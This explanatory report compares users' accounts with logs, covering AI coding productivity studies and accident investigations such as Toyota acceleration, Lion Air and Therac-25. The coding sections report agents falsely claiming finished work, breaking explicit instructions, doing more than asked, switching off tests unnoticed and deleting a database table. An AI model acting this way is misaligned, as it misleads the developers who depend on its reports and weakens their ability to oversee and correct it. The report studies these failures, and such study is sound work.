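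Someone still has to verify a report after it is submitted. A company that receives a complaint about a deleted table may be able to find the session in its logs, if the developer gave enough detail and the company kept the data. Other readers would still have to rely on the company's word. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggest a mandatory repository under federal oversight, which would allow "first-hand, validated reports that can be investigated".

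The same slides suggest a channel that removes reporters' identities, so that engineers can describe failures without fear of reprisal. This would probably bring in more reports from insiders, but investigators can't ask an unknown person for a session log. ARI proposes a compromise, partly modelled on ASRS. Reporters could give their names to the system's staff and remain anonymous to everyone else. The staff could then ask a developer what the database log showed, and ask again after the company had investigated.

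Collecting near misses could make an incident database less dominated by disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers near-miss reporting among the lessons from nine case studies of safety-critical industries. With an AI agent, a near miss might be a reset command that a developer stopped just before it reached the live database. The developer could report it only if they had read the command, so reports of near misses would come mostly from the people who watched their agents most closely.

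## Users' reports compared with logs of AI-assisted work

A few studies include both people's accounts of working with AI and a record of the same work, or of similar work by others. Nearly all are about programming.

### Twenty per cent faster or nineteen per cent slower

The clearest comparison comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as fixing reported bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in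 agent, with the Claude models of the time.

The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The developers defined the tasks before the random draw, so AI couldn't appear helpful merely because it produced more lines of code or led people to choose easier jobs.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
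| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Result of the trial | +19% |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the developers' average estimate would have been 22 percentage points too optimistic.

The trial's own result was based on how long developers said they had spent on each task, which they reported after finishing it. The researchers compared these reported times with and without AI. The trial therefore compares two kinds of self-report from the same people, their reports on single tasks and their overall estimate of what AI did for them.

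Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A developer who correctly reports the 119 minutes but believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes (119 / 0.8). The mistake is then in the 149-minute estimate, since nobody observed that time. Developers may instead have forgotten the individual times by the end and judged the time saved by how fast the work had felt.

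Participants may also have misreported some task times. But people who thought AI was speeding them up would more likely have understated their times on AI tasks than overstated them, and understating them would have hidden a slowdown.

After doing the tasks, the developers lowered their average estimate by only four percentage points, from 24% to 20%. Experts who had done none of the work made the same kind of mistake. The developers' final estimate may therefore have owed more to common expectations of AI than to anything they noticed while using it. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar argument about how people explain their own behaviour.

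### The same belief with better tools

The old slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, as developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

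METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

A returning developer who kept saying "AI makes me about 20% faster" throughout 2025 would have been badly wrong early in the year and roughly right later, even without getting any better at judging. So if such a claim is true today, that is little evidence that the person making it could have told if it were false.

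Developers seem to know something about which tasks suit AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the new data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. Developers may be better at comparing how much AI helps on different tasks than at estimating the size of the speedup.

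Agents have also made it harder to report how long a single task took. Some participants told METR that they struggled with this because they did unrelated work while the agent ran. A developer who starts an agent, spends 40 minutes on something else, and then checks the result for five minutes could reasonably report either five minutes or 45.

In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times as high with AI as without it, depending on the question. Both answers can be sincere, since a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it. A researcher who then says "it saved me a week" is right about the dashboard but greatly exaggerates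 the benefit to the research.

Respondents may not even have had a definite number in mind. METR designed two of its questions about value to be roughly equivalent, but people's answers to them differed noticeably. One question asked how long the past month's work would have taken without AI, and the other asked about the fraction of that work's value.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the first trial, so they may have corrected for people's usual optimism, or overcorrected. They may also do work where AI helps less. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR was able to review public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

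As far as METR knows, the first trial is the only study to have collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. It had 16 participants, and they used tools that few developers would choose now, so it would be a mistake to subtract 40 points from every colleague's estimate.

Logs can't easily replace users' estimates of time saved. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. The conversations don't show how long the task would have taken without AI, so Claude has to guess, as a user would in a survey. They also leave out work that people did elsewhere, such as checking or correcting an answer, and Anthropic accepts that this may inflate the estimated savings.

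In a study of software engineers' output, the research group Epoch AI treats its estimate of the time saved as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. METR (2026) similarly warns, in an analysis of agent transcripts, that a tenfold time saving on the tasks people give to agents does not mean those people produce ten times as much value.

### Changes in habits that few people mentioned

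Surveys can also miss changes in how people work. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared survey answers with telemetry, which is data about users' actions that a program sends to its maker. JetBrains, which makes code editors, supplied two years of telemetry from 800 devices. Users of half the devices used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, while users of the other half never used it. The survey went to a separate group, 62 of whom had used AI for coding.

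Of those 62 developers, 82.3% said AI had made them more productive, and 56.5% said they spent less time coding. In the telemetry, the average number of characters AI users typed per month grew by 587 each month, compared with 75 for non-users.

| Habit in the survey | More | No change | Less | What the telemetry counted | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
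| Editing one's own code | 43.5% | 50% | 6.5% | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Using code from elsewhere | 37.1% | 43.5% | 19.4% | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Switching context | 25.8% | 53.2% | 21% | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI often reshapes work without developers being aware of it. That is plausible for switching between windows, because few people would notice a slow increase or remember it for a survey. The monthly number of switches grew by 6.4 each month, which adds up to about 150 extra switches a month after two years, or about seven per working day.

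Developers may have been more aware of changes in their editing than in their context switching. Of the 31 who reported any change in editing, 27 said they did more of it, which agrees with the rise in deletions. Of the 29 who reported a change in context switching, only 16 said they did more, little better than chance. This may be because people usually delete code deliberately, because they dislike it, but switch windows on the way to doing something else.

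The survey and the telemetry measure slightly different things, though. The survey question was about switching between tasks or thought processes. A developer who opens a chatbot in a browser and returns to the editor has switched windows but may have been thinking about the same bug throughout. One architect in the survey reported no longer switching contexts, because AI had removed the need to search Google. This could be true even if the editor recorded more switches.

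The comparison also can't show that any particular person was wrong, because the survey and telemetry came from different people. People who adopted AI may have been getting busier anyway, and some of the increase may have come before they started using the assistant regularly. The data end in October 2024, before agents became common. A developer who gives whole tasks to an agent might type very little, so telemetry that counts keystrokes would record little activity even on a productive day.

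More output is weak evidence of higher productivity. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% productivity boost in late 2025, along with more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per engineer. Becker and colleagues caution against this kind of measure because developers using AI may split the same work into more pull requests.

### Knowing that one doesn't understand the code

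People can judge some things about their work with AI fairly well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of noughts and crosses. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the program themselves.

After submitting the game, students rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood their code and how easily they could add to it. They also answered 12 questions about their own program without being able to view all of its code, and then had 20 minutes to add new features without the agent.

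Agent users met more of the game's requirements but understood their code less well. When asked which of two equivalent snippets came from their own program, they were right 59% of the time, not much better than guessing, while chatbot users were right 96% of the time. Agent users did almost as well as the others at predicting how a change to the code would affect the game (74% against 75%), so they apparently knew the game's behavior better than the contents of its files.

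On average, students who rated their understanding one point higher scored about 12 percentage points higher on the comprehension questions, and those who rated the code one point easier to extend scored about 17 points higher on the follow-up task. The ratings accounted for roughly a third of the variation in comprehension scores and a fifth of the variation in follow-up scores.

The match between students' ratings and their comprehension scores shows some self-knowledge, but it is limited. The analysis combined both groups, and agent users had lower ratings and lower scores, so part of the match could come from students knowing that an agent had written their code. The combined figures don't show how well the ratings would distinguish agent users who understood the program from those who didn't.

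The study's design suggests why these students judged themselves more accurately than the developers in METR's trial did. The students only had to assess what they knew at that moment, which they could test by trying to remember what a function did, while the developers had to compare their work with work that never happened. The students were also answering about a single program they had just finished, and the effort of making it gave them a useful clue to how much they knew. One student wrote of using the agent, "I didn't have to think at all."

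The ratings were also tested less strictly. They only had to rise and fall with the scores, while METR checked whether an estimate was the right size. If every developer in METR's trial had been too optimistic by the same 39 points, their estimates could still have ranked them correctly from least to most helped.

In a smaller experiment, users' feelings and the measurements also changed in the same direction. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, had 20 students work with both GitHub Copilot, which they already used, and a more autonomous agent. With the agent, students spent about half as much of their own time on the tasks and reported a lower mental load, again describing something they had just experienced.

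A developer who says "I don't really understand what it wrote" is therefore more credible than one who says "it saved me three hours". But admitting this may not change what the developer does. Students in Balepur's experiment recognised that they understood less when they used the agent, and still preferred to use it.

### Objections made during the work

Developers often tell an agent what it has done wrong, so session logs also contain a kind of account that surveys can't collect. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code projects and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second check removed almost half of the model's findings, including some where the model had flagged a fault that the developer never complained about. Two experts reviewed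 a sample of 200 from the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% to be genuine.

| What the agent did, according to the objection | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% |

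The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories. Very few episodes resembled the deletion of the table. In about 90%, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust, and 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse.

An objection typed during a session is still the developer's own account, but they write it before their memory fades and before they know how the session will end. The log also preserves the request that came before it. In 44% of the episodes where an agent misread the developer's intention, the developer had left something important out of the request. One developer wanted separate pages and asked for "pagination", but got a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. By the next day, a developer might clearly remember the wrong result but have mostly forgotten the vague request.

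Developers write to an agent to get the work fixed, and they usually have no colleague or manager to convince, so they have less reason to protect themselves but also less reason to be exact. "Still broken" is enough to make an agent try again, but it would be little use to anyone else as a report.

Developers can also be wrong. Typically, an agent reported that a feature worked, the developer replied that it didn't, and the study counted the agent's report as false. This is reasonable, since the developer had usually just looked at the result. But they may have been looking at an old copy of the page, and the log often lacks the files needed to check. In about 48% of the episodes involving a false report, the log did not show what had caused the problem.

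These objections support the complaints about false completion messages in the survey by Wu and colleagues, since they came from different people and were collected by a different method. Misreporting made up a growing share of objections between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of objections was falling, so agents did not necessarily misreport their work more often.

Many failures never lead to an objection. A developer may fix a small bug by hand, undo an edit or abandon the session without complaining. Tang and colleagues expect developers to object more reliably to a broken instruction than to a minor coding error, so the table probably understates how common faulty code is. They cite an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the final saved version. Some of the missing code may have been good, but developers seem to discard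 a lot of agents' work, and they don't have to explain why.

The study also leaves out failures that developers missed, because it counted a failure only when a developer objected. If an agent switched off a test and nobody noticed, the session would look the same as one in which everything went well.

Successes are also hard to see in the logs. In 91% of episodes, the log did not show whether anyone had solved the problem. People tend to write when something is wrong and move on when it works. A reader who judged agents by these conversations alone could easily underestimate them, while one who counted only sessions without objections could greatly overestimate them.

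### What the records contain and who holds them

Researchers use "logs" to mean several kinds of record, each with different gaps.

| Record | What it contains | What it usually leaves out | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved agent session | Requests, replies, commands and their output | Edits made elsewhere, full project files, the developer's intentions | The developer or the AI company |
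| Version history | Saved code changes, sometimes with the agent's name | Requests, supervision, discarded work | The project's owners |
| Editor telemetry | Counts and times of actions | The purpose of the actions, work in other programs | The editor's maker |
| Screen recording | Whatever was visible on the screen | Intentions, actions that the screen didn't show | The person or team that made it |

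A missing record of an agent can be especially misleading. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, looked for signs of agents in projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Some agents sign their changes as a co-author, but developers can switch this off, and some write standing instructions telling the agent not to sign. More than 40% of the projects with signs of agent use had no such signs in their saved changes. So an unsigned change can't support a developer's claim to have written it alone. The developer may not be able to tell from memory either, because people are bad at remembering which ideas came from a chatbot.

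Differences between tools can also distort a comparison. In October 2025, a tracking website showed that project owners had accepted 86.6% of pull requests from Codex but only 63.2% of those from GitHub Copilot. This was probably because Codex users revised more of the work in private, while Copilot opened draft pull requests and improved them in public. Without the drafts, Copilot's rate was 93.1%. The overall rates could have made a developer who found Copilot just as good as Codex seem wrong.

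Records of approval need similar care. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who accepted an agent's changes file by file scored 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for those whose changes were accepted automatically when they sent their next request. Each group had only six or seven students, and those who accepted changes file by file already knew more about programming. How someone accepted a change may still be better evidence of whether they read it than the acceptance alone. But automatic approval isn't always a sign of neglect. Wu and colleagues cite records from Claude Code in which experienced users turned it on more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

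Logs don't contain the developer's intentions, so researchers have to ask. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 76 people complete a short programming task, then watch a recording of their screen and label what they had been trying to do in each part. The labels are still self-reports, but the recording showed participants the order of events, so they didn't have to remember everything at once. A colleague could similarly go through the session log with the developer who lost the table and ask at each step what the developer expected.

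Users' reports can be compared with logs only if somebody can open the logs. According to Robbes and colleagues, Codex recorded detailed traces of its work and linked to them from pull requests, but outsiders could not open the links because the traces were on OpenAI's servers. JetBrains let researchers analyse its telemetry but not publish the raw data. A company whose product may have caused harm can also hold the best record of it, a problem that crash investigators have met with carmakers. Tang and colleagues studied sessions that developers had chosen to publish. Those developers may have been unusually keen on agents, and they could have left out or deleted any session that embarrassed them.

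Even a complete conversation may not be enough for an investigation. Many of the published sessions did not record which model the agent was using, so nobody could check whether a bad week coincided with a faulty update. To explain the deleted table, an investigator would want the exact text the model received, including standing instructions, and the agent's commands with the database's responses. They would also need the permission settings, the versions of the model and the software around it, and the state of the database beforehand. The developer may have the conversation, the employer may have the database log, and only the AI company may know exactly which version was running. If the developer has deleted the session, the employer may have no evidence of the request except the developer's memory.

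## Accident investigations that tested the operator's account

After a fatal crash or a criminal conviction, investigators and courts can sometimes obtain records that a developer with a missing database table could not. These cases show in detail how operators, and the companies behind their machines, came to be wrong. They can't show how often this happens, because people investigate this closely only when something has gone badly wrong.

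### Drivers who said they were braking

Thousands of drivers have complained to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, that their Toyotas accelerated on their own. Many added that the brakes did not work. Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) examined whether faulty electronics could also be responsible.

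The agency tested drivers' accounts against event data recorders, which save a car's speed, accelerator position and brake-light status for about five seconds before an impact. It could not read Toyota's recorders until March 2010, and Toyota had said there was only one prototype reader in North America. By August, inspectors had examined 58 vehicles, 52 of which had usable data. NHTSA (2011) sorted the incidents as follows.

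| Finding | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration | 12 |
| Floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| Driver probably pressed the wrong pedal | 39 |

In 29 of the 39 wrong-pedal cases, the recorder showed no braking. In six more, the driver braked only in the last second or so.

One typical driver was parking outside a hair salon. He said that his foot was on the brake when the car lunged through the front window, and that the engine was still roaring as he braked. The driver in the floor mat case said much the same. He had sped up to pass another car before a motorway exit, then braked, at one point with both feet, and scraped along a guardrail to try to stop. The recorders gave very different pictures of the two events. (The accelerator signal is about 0.8 volts when the pedal is at rest.)

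| Time before impact | Salon: speed | Salon: accelerator | Salon: brake | Exit: speed | Exit: accelerator | Exit: brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 3.7 mph | 0.86 V | Off | 63.4 mph | 2.89 V | On |
| 4 seconds | 3.7 mph | 0.82 V | Off | 57.2 mph | 2.89 V | On |
| 3 seconds | 3.7 mph | 0.98 V | Off | 52.2 mph | 2.89 V | On |
| 2 seconds | 9.9 mph | 0.78 V | Off | 51.0 mph | 2.93 V | On |
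| 1 second | 13.7 mph | 3.71 V | Off | 51.0 mph | 2.93 V | On |
| About impact | 19.9 mph | 1.37 V | Off | 47.2 mph | 2.93 V | On |

The recorder confirmed that the driver at the exit had braked, but it also showed that his accelerator was well down throughout. That data alone could have suggested that he was pressing both pedals. Inspectors found a rubber mat in the back of the car and dirt marks showing that it normally lay over the driver's carpet mat. When they put it back, they could recreate the trapped pedal. The recorder had measured the pedal's position correctly but couldn't show what was holding it down.

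The claim "I was braking" therefore did little to show which driver was right. Other details in their accounts, such as the car's speed, how long the event lasted and where it happened, were more useful. NHTSA thinks that trapped pedals cause most of the rare, prolonged events at high speed, and that pressing the wrong pedal causes most sudden surges in car parks.

Some accounts were partly right. A driver leaving a parking garage reported pressing the brake with both feet. The recorder showed braking for a second or two, which slowed the car by about 6 mph, but with the accelerator fully down the whole time. The inspectors found this odd enough to run extra checks on the circuits. They found no fault and counted the incident as a wrong-pedal case.

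NHTSA also ran tests that didn't depend on the recorders, and they showed that working brakes could overcome a wide-open throttle. For an electronic fault to make a car surge while the driver was braking hard, the brakes would have had to fail at the same moment, and investigators found no fault that would cause both. The exception is a long surge in which the driver pumps the brakes, because pumping can use up the vacuum that assists them.

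### Why 39 out of 40 is not an error rate

NHTSA accepted 40 events as unintended acceleration and attributed 39 of them to drivers. But the inspectors did not choose vehicles at random. A keyword search had found 6,687 likely complaints of unintended acceleration, of which 2,203 concerned Toyotas whose recorders could save data from before a crash. Only 579 of those involved a crash, and 114 were recent enough for the evidence to be fresh. Inspectors examined 22 of the 114 and found the other vehicles they examined through police, insurers, the media and Toyota.

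The recorders save data only if there is an impact, so they would have no record of a stuck accelerator if the driver managed to stop without crashing. The sample also left out the 2002–2006 Camry, which had drawn more complaints than other Toyota models, because its recorder did not save data from before a crash.

Some Camry owners were right about a fault in the electronics. Tiny metal growths called tin whiskers can short-circuit the pedal sensor. The pedal then does nothing at first, and the car jerks forward when the driver presses further. Among 831 complaints about Camrys, NHTSA found two that this fault explained and two more that it may have explained. All four drivers had described these symptoms, and none had crashed.

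The safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011) argued that the whiskers deserved further study and that NASA, which had examined the electronics for NHTSA, had asked too narrow a question. NASA's engineers had confirmed that two faults could in theory combine to open the throttle without the car detecting them. NHTSA replied that the two faults would have to fall within precise electrical ranges and happen in the right order, so for every undetected pair there should be many that the car did detect. Those detected pairs would leave fault codes and warranty claims, and NHTSA found no sign of them.

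That is good evidence against a common electronic fault, though it can't rule out a very rare one. The number of complaints is much weaker evidence either way. Of 75 complaints about fatal incidents since 2000, 64 arrived after Toyota announced the floor mat recall in October 2009, though most of the incidents happened before then. Some came from relatives looking for an explanation years after the incident.

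### How a driver can sincerely report braking

NHTSA described drivers' claims to have braked as apparently made in good faith. Two decades earlier, the psychologist Richard Schmidt had explained in *Unintended acceleration* (1989) how a driver could be mistaken about this. In his account, the driver decides to brake, but small variations in how the muscles carry out the movement land the foot on the accelerator. Nothing about the decision feels wrong to the driver, because it was correct.

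When the car moves, the driver presses harder on the accelerator, believing it is the brake, and the car goes faster. Schmidt reviewed episodes lasting up to 12 seconds. In *Cars gone wild*, Schmidt and Young (2010) argue that a panicked driver can't work out what is happening in the few seconds before the crash. All the driver's evidence fits a brake failure, since they meant to brake, felt a pedal under their foot, and the car sped up.

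Many drivers recognise their pedal errors. Schmidt and Young searched North Carolina police reports from 1979 to 1995 and found 3,740 accidents that clearly involved one. In about three quarters of them, the driver's foot had slipped off the brake, which is probably easier to feel than a foot landing on the wrong pedal from the start. They found only 39 accidents in which a car surged soon after being put in gear and the driver did not admit an error. In 24 of these, the driver blamed the accelerator or throttle.

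Police reports can't show that those 39 drivers were wrong. Better evidence comes from a change to the cars. Manufacturers added a lock that keeps the gear lever in Park until the driver presses the brake, and surges at start-up fell by about 60%. A lock that only checks the driver's foot should not have prevented many surges if faulty electronics were causing them. Schmidt and Young go further and suggest that essentially all the newer complaints may come from pedal errors. The floor mat and tin whisker cases show that this is too strong. (One of the paper's listed affiliations is Exponent, a firm that analyses failures for industry, though it declares no commercial conflict of interest.)

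A driver's statement "I pressed the brake" is good evidence that the driver meant to brake and was pressing something. Similarly, a developer who says "I told it to use the test database" may be reporting the menu option they meant to choose.

### The Tesla petition and errors in the recorders

In 2019, Brian Sparks petitioned NHTSA to recall Tesla's cars for sudden acceleration. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) reviewed 217 crashes, including 203 he had identified. The agency had recorder, log or video data for 118 (54%). Such data were not available for another 80, and the agency did not obtain them for the remaining 19.

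In the crashes that NHTSA classed as sudden acceleration and had data for, 90% of drivers did not brake, and the rest braked less than a second before impact. In 97% of these crashes, the accelerator was at least 85% of the way down. The agency concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal and denied the petition.

One driver wrote that she had stopped and was waiting for her garage door to open fully when the car surged into a wall. Tesla's video showed that the car never stopped and the garage stayed closed. The log showed the accelerator going from 0% to 88% in about a second. But it also showed that she released the pedal and braked about 0.4 seconds before impact, so she was right that she had braked.

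The crash recorder had missed that braking. More seriously, an error in Tesla's reporting software made the recorder's report show the car slowing down when it was speeding up, and the reverse. An engineer, Ronald Belt, accepted these figures and theorized that a faulty switch had made the brake pedal work as an accelerator. NHTSA noticed that the recorder's speed readings contradicted its acceleration readings, and Tesla confirmed and corrected the error. Someone who had only the recorder's report could have accepted Belt's false theory and wrongly concluded that the driver never touched the brake.

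Even working recorders have limits. NHTSA's *Supplemental Report, DP14-003, EDR Examples* warns that a Toyota Corolla's recorder samples different readings at different intervals and may not capture a whole crash. According to a Federal Register notice, one Corolla owner nevertheless cited his car's recorder as evidence for his side.

Another owner had complained that his empty Tesla drove itself down a driveway and hit a parked car. Sparks saw this as a case that nobody could blame on a driver pressing the wrong pedal. As with "it got confused", the owner was right about what happened, since the car had moved with nobody in it, but wrong about why. He said the front wheels were receiving power, but the log showed no power to any wheel, and NHTSA concluded that the car had probably slid on fresh snow.

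NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023) records that in June 2023 the agency accepted a petition to re-evaluate the denial. This is a smaller step than opening a defect investigation. The petition argues that high demands on the cars' 12-volt electrical systems may have caused some or all of the crashes, a theory that EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026) traces to Belt. The same article reports that the petition was still unresolved in March 2026.

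If an electrical disturbance could imitate a pedal press, the recorder might store a press that never happened, because its data come from the same sensors that control the motor. NHTSA responded in 2021 that each pedal has two independent sensors with different voltage patterns, and that a separate processor checks them against each other. The brake data are also hard to explain this way, because a false accelerator signal could make the car surge but would not erase the signal from a driver who was pressing the brake.

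In a petition that NHTSA denied in March 2026, Costas Lakafossis accepted that drivers press the wrong pedal but argued that Tesla's design makes this more likely. Drivers get used to slowing the car by lifting off the accelerator, he said, and may then press it in an emergency (Federal Register, 2026). NHTSA cited very few relevant incidents, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026). Whatever the petition's merits, Lakafossis was right to separate the driver's mistake from its cause, because a recorder can show which pedal a driver pressed without showing whether a different design would have prevented the mistake.

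### What the Lion Air crew left out

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a serious fault. The stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, came on at take-off and stayed on throughout the flight, Business Standard reported from the investigators' preliminary findings. An automatic anti-stall system also kept pushing the nose down. The crew switched it off and flew on by hand, according to DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy*.

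They landed safely and reported problems to the airline's engineers, who checked the aircraft and cleared it to fly. It crashed the next morning, killing all 189 people on board.

KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, compares the crew's written account with the flight data in its final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). In the maintenance log, the captain wrote that the airspeed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light for pressure in the control system had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker or the switches that had stopped the nose from dropping. KNKT lists this omission among the factors that contributed to the crash.

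Every entry in the log was true, but the entries directed the engineers to faulty readings that were already familiar. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the log had recorded several airspeed and altitude problems since 26 October. The next crew did not know that the same aircraft had pitched towards a dive the night before, or that using two switches had solved the problem. They were still struggling with the anti-stall system when they crashed.

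Nobody could fly for over an hour without noticing a stick shaker, so this omission differs from the many that happen because an operator never noticed an event. The captain may have thought the log was for faults that engineers could fix, not for what the crew did about them. He may also have had a reason to play down the flight. The Jakarta Post (2018) quotes investigators as saying that a flight in that condition "should not have been continued".

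The crew also could report only the anti-stall system's effects, not its cause, because Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manuals. A plain description such as "the nose kept going down until we switched off the electric trim" would still have helped. After the crash, Lion Air told its pilots to give engineers a "full comprehensive description" of defects.

If a developer reports that "the test database was missing some rows" but doesn't mention stopping the agent halfway through a reset, a colleague could repair the data and start the same agent again.

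### A fault the manufacturer could not reproduce

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and several died. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated them, so some of the technical history is missing.

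The manufacturer, AECL, had trouble believing the early reports. After one accident it ran repeated tests and could not reproduce the error, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015). Its engineers guessed that switches on the machine's turntable had briefly failed, and redesigned that part. All the later accidents happened with the new design in place.

In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor back, corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain. It also displayed a dose much lower than planned, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had actually received an enormous overdose, and told staff he had felt something like an electric shock.

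AECL's engineers tested the machine, could not reproduce Malfunction 54, and said an overdose was impossible. The hospital had its wiring checked for an electrical fault and put the machine back into use. About three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction, Malfunction 54 appeared again, and another patient received a fatal dose.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then took the machine out of service and worked through the sequence with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that if she finished correcting the screen within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software could fail to register the change. The screen then showed the right treatment while the machine was set up for a different one. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the error reliably. AECL's staff could not reproduce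 it until he told them to type quickly.

Hager wrote out the steps in Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a [AECL] Therac-25 Linear Accelerator*, starting with setting up the room and closing the door. Anyone with a Therac-25 could then follow the instructions and measure the dose, without having to decide whether to trust the operator.

AECL's failure to reproduce the fault was weak evidence against the operator's account, because its testers did not enter treatments the way someone who did it all day would. Anthropic's staff also could not at first reproduce the faults that Claude Code users had reported.

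The machine's display was dangerously wrong because the chambers that measured the dose could not handle so much radiation. *The Operator Interface* notes that the program did not warn operators when this happened. The patient's complaint, which conflicted with the reading on the screen, was correct.

According to *The Operator Interface*, one operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunction messages because they were common and most had nothing to do with patient safety. Developers who approve dozens of harmless commands a day may become insensitive to permission requests in the same way. But the operator's habit doesn't make her account of the keystrokes less accurate, and AECL needed that account to find the fault.

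### Shortfalls that existed only in the software

From about 2000, sub-postmasters, who run local post offices in Britain, had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Many said Horizon showed shortfalls they could not explain. The Post Office treated the figures as evidence of missing money and made sub-postmasters repay it, and many went to prison for theft or false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions.

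In 2019, a High Court judge agreed with sub-postmasters that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. In 2024, Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds of convictions.

The evidence against the sub-postmasters came from Horizon, the system they said was at fault. NHTSA had checked Toyota's recorders against separate instruments on a track and against the physical damage to each car. Sub-postmasters could sometimes check Horizon in a similar way against their branch's paper receipts and cash, but they could not see Fujitsu's records of bugs in the system.

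The Post Office's Horizon system handled nearly all transactions correctly, but a particular shortfall could still easily be false. Suppose that 10,000 branches submit accounts in a month. Staff steal money at ten of them, and the software creates a false shortfall at another ten. The software is right about 99.9% of branches, yet half of the 20 shortfalls are false, so anyone who believed them all because the software is usually right would accuse ten innocent people.

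Reports from many branches should have been strong evidence of a fault, because sub-postmasters in different towns had mostly not heard each other's stories. But many have said the helpline told them nobody else was having the problem. So each appeared to be a lone person disputing the output of a reliable machine, and some began to doubt themselves.

### Presuming that the computer worked

English law made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer-generated document in a criminal case to prove that the computer had been working properly. Since its repeal, according to a UK government press release, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

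In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby calls the presumption naive but acknowledges that it speeds up cases and spares courts from having to examine every system technically. Without it, a prosecutor might have to call a software engineer to prove that a till receipt was right, which few people would want.

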